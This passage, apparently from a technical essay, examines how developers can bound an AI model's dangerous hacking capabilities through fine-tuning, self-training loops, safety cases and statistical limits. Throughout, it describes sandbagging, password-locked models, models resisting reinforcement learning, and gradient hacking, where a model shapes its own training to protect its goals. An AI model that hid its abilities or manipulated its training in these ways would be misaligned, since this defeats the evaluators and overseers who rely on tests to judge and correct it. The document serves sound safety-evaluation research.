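To support the claim that this procedure got no further, the evaluator also has to measure the final score on tasks outside the training set, with enough attempts to make the score precise. Even then, the claim describes only one past experiment, so it would remain true if someone else did better the next day.

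The claim about users is a prediction that rests on assumptions the loop's own data cannot establish. The test tasks must resemble the real harm. The evaluator must have tried at least as hard as any user will, with tools and data at least as good. The model must not have held back, and important conditions, such as who can fine-tune the model, must stay the same after the test.

### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

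Developers who release a model because it scored low are relying on the prediction, usually without stating it. A safety case makes the prediction explicit, because it is an argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for an "inability" argument, which is that a model could not cause unacceptable harm by hacking even without safeguards.

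Their example is whether a model could raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer uses capture-the-flag exercises as a proxy for that work and measures how people at each level score. It then has to show that a non-expert with the model stays below the apprentice's threshold, and that neither careless testing nor sandbagging made the model look weaker than it is. Fine-tuning provides evidence for this last claim.

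Goemans and colleagues list ways in which the argument could fail, but they assume some of its links without support, including that careless testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score. Their template treats each claim as simply true, though they suggest that later versions could attach probabilities. If an argument needs five independent claims and the developer is 90 per cent sure of each, the probability that all five are true is only 59 per cent.

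*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument but does not claim that it would be sound or sufficient, even for near-future systems. The argument has since become much less useful for the strongest models in hacking and biology, where OpenAI treats even its cheapest GPT-5.6 model as High. It can still apply to weaker models, including candidates for open release, and to more serious thresholds that a model has not reached.

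### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose the retrained model fails all of 300 independent attempts. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. So the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the success rate is about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

Even with a limit of 1 per cent, an attacker who can try many times may be likely to succeed. A model with a true rate of 0.5 per cent would fail all 300 attempts about 22 per cent of the time. An attacker who used that model to try the same task 1,000 times would have a 1 − 0.995^1000, or 99 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that this attacker has less than a 1 per cent chance, the evaluator would need about 300,000 failures in a row. That is more than nine times as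 many attempts as Greenblatt and colleagues' model made in a whole training run.

The arrangement of the attempts matters as well as their number. Suppose the 300 failures consist of ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, all by a model from a single training run:

| Quantity | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|
| Average success rate on the 30 tasks | 1% |
| Success rate on one task chosen in advance | 26% |
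| Share of similar tasks the model could solve every time | 10% |
| Share of similar training runs that would produce a model able to do the tasks | 95% |

The figure for similar tasks assumes that the evaluator drew the 30 tasks at random from a larger collection. More attempts at the same 30 would not improve it. All the limits also assume that attempts fail independently. If a faulty tool spoiled every attempt, the 300 failures would be just one piece of evidence about the tool.

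The last row is most often overlooked. The 1 per cent limit applies only to one checkpoint (one saved version of the model) on the tasks tested. An attacker would train a different checkpoint, using other data and another random starting point. A single failed training run is almost no evidence of how often such runs would succeed, and even after five failed runs, the success rate could be as high as 45 per cent.

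### Limits on people and limits on the model

Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk* splits the prediction into a part about people and a part about the model. *Human-bounding* elicitation estimates the most that human adversaries could get out of a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building software around it. *Generalisation-bounding* elicitation estimates how dangerous the model's own behaviour could become if something it encounters in deployment unlocks performance it didn't show in testing. In both cases the developer tests a stand-in and has to argue that it is at least as dangerous as the person or model it replaces.

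For people, this means comparing labour and skill. Clymer imagines a testing team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber the lone terrorists likely to try to misuse the model and be more skilled than them. But the comparison holds only under the conditions of the test. Researchers will keep publishing better ways to train models and build agents, and no testing team can do the work of all of them.

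A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the test as methods improve and restrict the model if the result changes. Once the weights are public, the developer can do little in response to a new result. Older industries already expect safety assessments to be kept up to date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that engineers develop from the start of a system's design until they decommission the system.

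A limit on risk from the model's own behaviour depends on different assumptions. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it must also underperform on the training tasks, or training will have nothing to correct. The grader must give the underperformance a lower mark, training must then remove it, and the improvement must carry over to the test.

Even the first of these premises is doubtful when there are few tasks. In Clymer's example, a developer has ten dangerous tasks and puts five in the training set and five in the test set. A model might hold back only on secretly cooperating with other AI systems, since that ability is especially useful strategically. If that task is in the test set, the model is never trained on the one task where it holds back.

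Training on demonstrations could also fail because a model may be able to tell that it did not write them. It could then imitate them during training and return to underperforming when it writes its own answers. The self-training loop avoids this because the model wrote all the examples. It also lets the model use methods that no human would think of demonstrating, whereas imitating people might make it perform worse. But the evaluator has no assurance that the model will produce good attempts.

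A developer could instead argue that the model isn't sandbagging. In January 2025, Clymer thought that models could not yet sandbag selectively, in which case prompting a helpful-only model would be enough. That argument is now harder to make because OpenAI has reported that Astra could underperform undetected when instructed to.

Password-locked models help test whether training removes underperformance, but only up to the level of ability that researchers already know how to bring out. If no known method reveals an ability, researchers cannot build a locked model to check whether the retraining loop would bring it out.

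### When can evaluators trust fine-tuning?

Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, asks what has to be true of a model before each kind of test is reliable:

| Test | What the model must not do |
|---|---|
| Prompting alone | Recognise the test and choose to score low |
| Reinforcement learning on the task | Avoid the good attempts that training would reinforce |
| Fine-tuning on independent examples | Interfere with how training changes it |

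Independent examples here are ones that the evaluator prepares in advance from the same collection as the test, so the model's behavior does not affect which ones are chosen. An evaluator might take a set of multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, divide it at random, fine-tune the model on one part and test it on the other.

The model could then resist only by *gradient hacking*, which means thinking in ways that alter the effect of training. For instance, a model might commit to failing badly whenever it notices that its goals have changed, so that training steers away from changing them. Hubinger thinks this is so difficult that evaluators can probably trust such tests until models are well beyond human ability. The exceptions are models that can edit their own weights or record such commitments in a database.

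The self-training loop also uses supervised fine-tuning, but it belongs with reinforcement learning in this scheme because the model's own attempts determine what it trains on. An evaluator therefore needs a separate reason to believe the model wasn't avoiding success before treating a failed loop as evidence that the model lacks the capability.

Hubinger's remedy is to fine-tune on weak human examples first, then use reinforcement learning to look for stronger performance. This works as long as the model can't tell which tasks people can demonstrate. If it can tell, it could do well on those tasks and still avoid succeeding at the others.

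Some indirect evidence suggests that gradient hacking is hard. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* considers attempts to build models that resist supervised fine-tuning (SFT). One method, TAR, adjusts a model's weights to make them resistant, but several hundred steps of further fine-tuning consistently undo the resistance. A model resisting from the inside would have fewer options than researchers who control the whole training process. However, better methods of resistance may appear, and the argument covers only fine-tuning on known answers. A comment under the post mentions a recent safety case that used such fine-tuning to limit how well a model could recognise its own writing, but left gradient hacking as a gap in the argument.

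*The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis* claims that, with rare exceptions, if a model that isn't wildly superhuman can do a task and people can check the result, then existing training methods can get the model to do it. If this were true of the self-training loop alone, a failed run with a good grader would be strong evidence that the model can't do the task. But Jang and colleagues' models resisted reinforcement learning on tasks they could do, which is a counterexample to that version. They don't refute the hypothesis as stated, because fine-tuning on good examples restored their performance.

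### Outspending the attacker

Evaluators can strengthen the prediction by training the model harder than any attacker could. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) accepts that an upper limit on risk may be easier to justify if evaluators have advantages that malicious actors lack, such as permission to fine-tune the model or access to a version without safety training. Attackers gain nearly the same advantages if the weights leak or the developer publishes them.

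Money is also a poor measure of effort. Goemans and colleagues point out that a state could have better training data than the evaluator because it owns a private database of software flaws. In the password experiments, one good demonstration often recovered as much capability as thousands of self-generated attempts. An attacker with a few worked examples could therefore outperform an evaluator with a far larger computing budget but no examples. More training isn't always better either. Wei and colleagues found that, when allowed many attempts, their hacking agent did worse after ten epochs of training than after five.

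The number of attackers matters too. Suppose 300 groups work independently, and each has a 1 per cent chance of finding a method that the evaluator missed. The chance that at least one group succeeds is 95 per cent, even if every group has less money and skill than the evaluator.

### Waiting for the score to level off

Goemans and colleagues recommend improving the prompts, software and fine-tuning until the model no longer fails for avoidable reasons and further effort brings diminishing returns. This is a sensible rule for when to stop, but a plateau in the score is weak evidence that the model has reached its limit.

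A loop can stall well below what the model could reach, as Chaudhry's did after one round. Sun and colleagues' puzzle-solving model stayed near zero for about 450 steps before jumping suddenly, so anyone who stopped after 300 would have reported a convincing plateau.

Small validation sets can also hide progress. With 20 tasks, the model could learn to solve one more task reliably, and the gain of five percentage points could still look like chance.

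A plateau is stronger evidence of a model's limit when several methods stop at the same score, especially if they tend to stall for different reasons. An evaluator might compare a self-training loop with GRPO, which learns from failures, and with a run that starts from weak demonstrations. All three would still use the same tools and grader, so a fault in either could limit all three scores.

### Extrapolating to more attempts and larger models

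Evaluators can sometimes forecast what more attempts would find. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem and found that the share of problems solved at least once often follows

pass@k ≈ exp(−a·k^(−b))

where a and b are positive numbers fitted to the results. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02 per cent of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt at each and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. A curve through those two points has a of about 8.5 and b of about 0.13, and it predicts about 23 per cent with a million attempts.

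The formula always approaches 100 per cent as the number of attempts, k, grows, so it can't show that a model is unable to do a task, only estimate how many attempts would be needed. Some results also fit it poorly, including those of a Llama 3 model on formal mathematical proofs. A family of older models called Pythia solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each, so there was no curve to fit.

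*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) helps explain why these forecasts are fragile. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Across a whole benchmark, the failure rate falls more slowly because success rates vary between problems, and particularly because some are close to zero. The forecast depends most on these near-zero rates, which a small test measures least accurately.

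*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a related method to extrapolate across prompts. It estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful output, even when no sampled output was harmful. It then used a curve of the same shape to forecast the highest probability among a much larger set of prompts. If the most dangerous of 100 prompts produces a harmful output once in 100 million tries, and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so once in a million, the curve predicts about one in 32,000 for the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts and one in 2,400 for the most dangerous of 100,000.

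When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten. Across all their tests of the most dangerous prompt, the forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time. The researchers assumed the larger set came from the same source as the smaller one, and that attackers did not adapt to what they saw.

Most of their measurements also relied on knowing a harmful answer, or a keyword from it, and computing the probability the model assigned to it. That is possible for a short piece of known information, but for an attack that nobody can write out, the evaluator would have to go back to sampling.

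Both forecasts keep the model fixed, while an attacker might retrain it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used training itself to make forecasts, though about larger models. Some abilities stay at chance level until models reach a certain strength and then begin to improve. Fine-tuning on a task makes this happen in weaker models, and more examples shift the point further. Snell and colleagues fitted this shift with

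E(D) = m·(log D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and m, α and C are fitted constants. E is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears, where loss measures how badly a model predicts text and is lower for stronger models. Extending the curve back to the small number of examples that fit in a prompt gives a forecast of E for models without fine-tuning.

With data from three-billion-parameter models, the forecasts came close to the point where the ability actually appeared on all four standard benchmarks. On a general-knowledge test, they worked for models trained with 4.3 times as much computation. The factor was 3.9 on school mathematics, but only 2.3 and 1.9 on the other two benchmarks. Snell and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's forecasts, which spanned a factor of 1,000 in computation but concerned abilities that had already appeared.

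The method needs a set of correct answers to fine-tune on, and for dangerous capabilities good examples are again scarce. It also forecasts what a larger model will do when prompted, not what more training would bring out of the model under test. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be less effective for agents, which have to combine many skills.

### Leaving a margin for better methods

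If nobody can forecast the best future method, a developer can act before the measured score reaches the dangerous level. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) recommend such a "safety buffer" in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

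Most of the paper compares techniques that improve a finished model. Because researchers had tested these on different benchmarks, Davidson and colleagues converted the results into a common measure, the *compute-equivalent gain*. This is the factor by which developers would have to increase the original training computation to get the same improvement. The gain was more than 5 for most of the techniques and more than 20 for some.

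One of these techniques, from work by Haluptzok and others, was a self-training loop. A model wrote programming puzzles and tried to solve them, a Python interpreter checked the solutions, and the model trained on the correct ones. The smallest model gained more from this than it would have from 22 times as much training computation, and the loop used only about 0.04 per cent of the original training computation. The baseline had not been fine-tuned for code, so the gain over a stronger baseline would be smaller. In a related experiment, a small model trained on a larger model's solutions. Its score rose from 7.5 to 21.5 per cent with unchecked solutions, and to 38.2 per cent when the interpreter removed the wrong ones.

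A 22-fold gain in computation doesn't translate into a number of points on a hacking test, and the measure is misleading on tasks where extra training computation barely helps. Davidson and colleagues calculated their figures from other researchers' published results, which may favour the techniques. The AI Security Institute's estimate of five to twenty times is similar.

Newer hacking experiments measure the gains from training directly, but the gains vary too much to suggest a single margin. Training raised the success rate of Normann and colleagues' small Linux agent by more than 50 points but barely changed gpt-oss's hacking scores. A 20-point margin would have been more than enough for gpt-oss but far too small for the Linux agent. A developer can choose a better margin by looking at models with similar previous training, but it still has to repeat the test when methods improve.

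### What a report on such a test could claim

Imagine that a developer tests a hosted model that users can prompt but not fine-tune. The attacker it has in mind is a small criminal group with $5,000 to spend on computing. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to document how they tried to bring out a model's abilities, and to give independent reviewers the transcripts as well as the report. The reviewers would need at least the following:

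| Item | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact checkpoint, without refusals, with a command line and standard security tools |
| Budget | Three training runs at $20,000 each, with 9,000 attempts per run, and 300 hours of staff time |
| Data split | 90 training, 20 validation and 40 test tasks, with no software flaw in more than one set |
| Stopping rule | Stop after two rounds without a higher validation score, as decided in advance |
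| Controls | New attempts by the original model, a copy trained on random marks, and a password-locked copy |
| Grader audit | A person reads 200 of the successes used for training and checks every failure on the hardest test tasks against the target's logs |

Twenty of the training tasks and ten of the test tasks require a complete break-in to a well-defended system. In each round the model makes 20 attempts at every training task. The first run goes like this:

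| Round | Successes in 1,800 attempts | Training tasks solved at least once | Validation score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 11 | 6% |
| 2 | 126 | 17 | 9% |
| 3 | 198 | 21 | 11% |
| 4 | 216 | 22 | 11% |
| 5 | 220 | 22 | 10% |

The developer keeps the model from round 3 and gives it 50 attempts at each test task. On the 30 ordinary tasks it succeeds in 180 of 1,500 attempts, or 12 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent for the original model. On the ten hardest tasks it never succeeds, and neither do the models from the other two runs.

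The copy trained on random marks scores 4 per cent on the ordinary tasks, so most of the improvement probably came from the grader's choice of attempts. On similar tasks, the loop recovers 70 per cent of the skill hidden in the password-locked copy. The developer can't run that control on the hardest tasks, because no version of its model can do them. The audit finds no false successes and no break-ins that the grader missed.

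The retrained model failed all 500 attempts at the hardest tasks, so its average success rate there is at most about 0.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. For a single target chosen in advance, the upper limit is 5.8 per cent, and at that rate an attacker with ten tries would succeed 45 per cent of the time. If the ten targets are a random sample of well-defended systems, the model might still be able to break into up to 26 per cent of such systems every time. Because there were only three training runs, all of which failed, up to 63 per cent of similar runs could still produce a more capable model.

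The developer can therefore report that the model, after this training, succeeded in about 12 per cent of attempts at the ordinary tasks, and that three runs of this procedure never produced a success on one of the hardest. It can also judge that users who can only prompt the model are unlikely to do better for now. To support that judgement, it has to explain why its testers are at least as capable as the criminal group, show that monitoring would limit the number of attempts, keep the weights secure and set a date for the next test.

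This test cannot show that the model is unable to break into well-defended systems. The model failed every attempt at the 20 hardest training tasks in every round, so it was retrained only on its solutions to easier ones. Even one worked solution to a hard task would give the next run a kind of training example that this run lacked.
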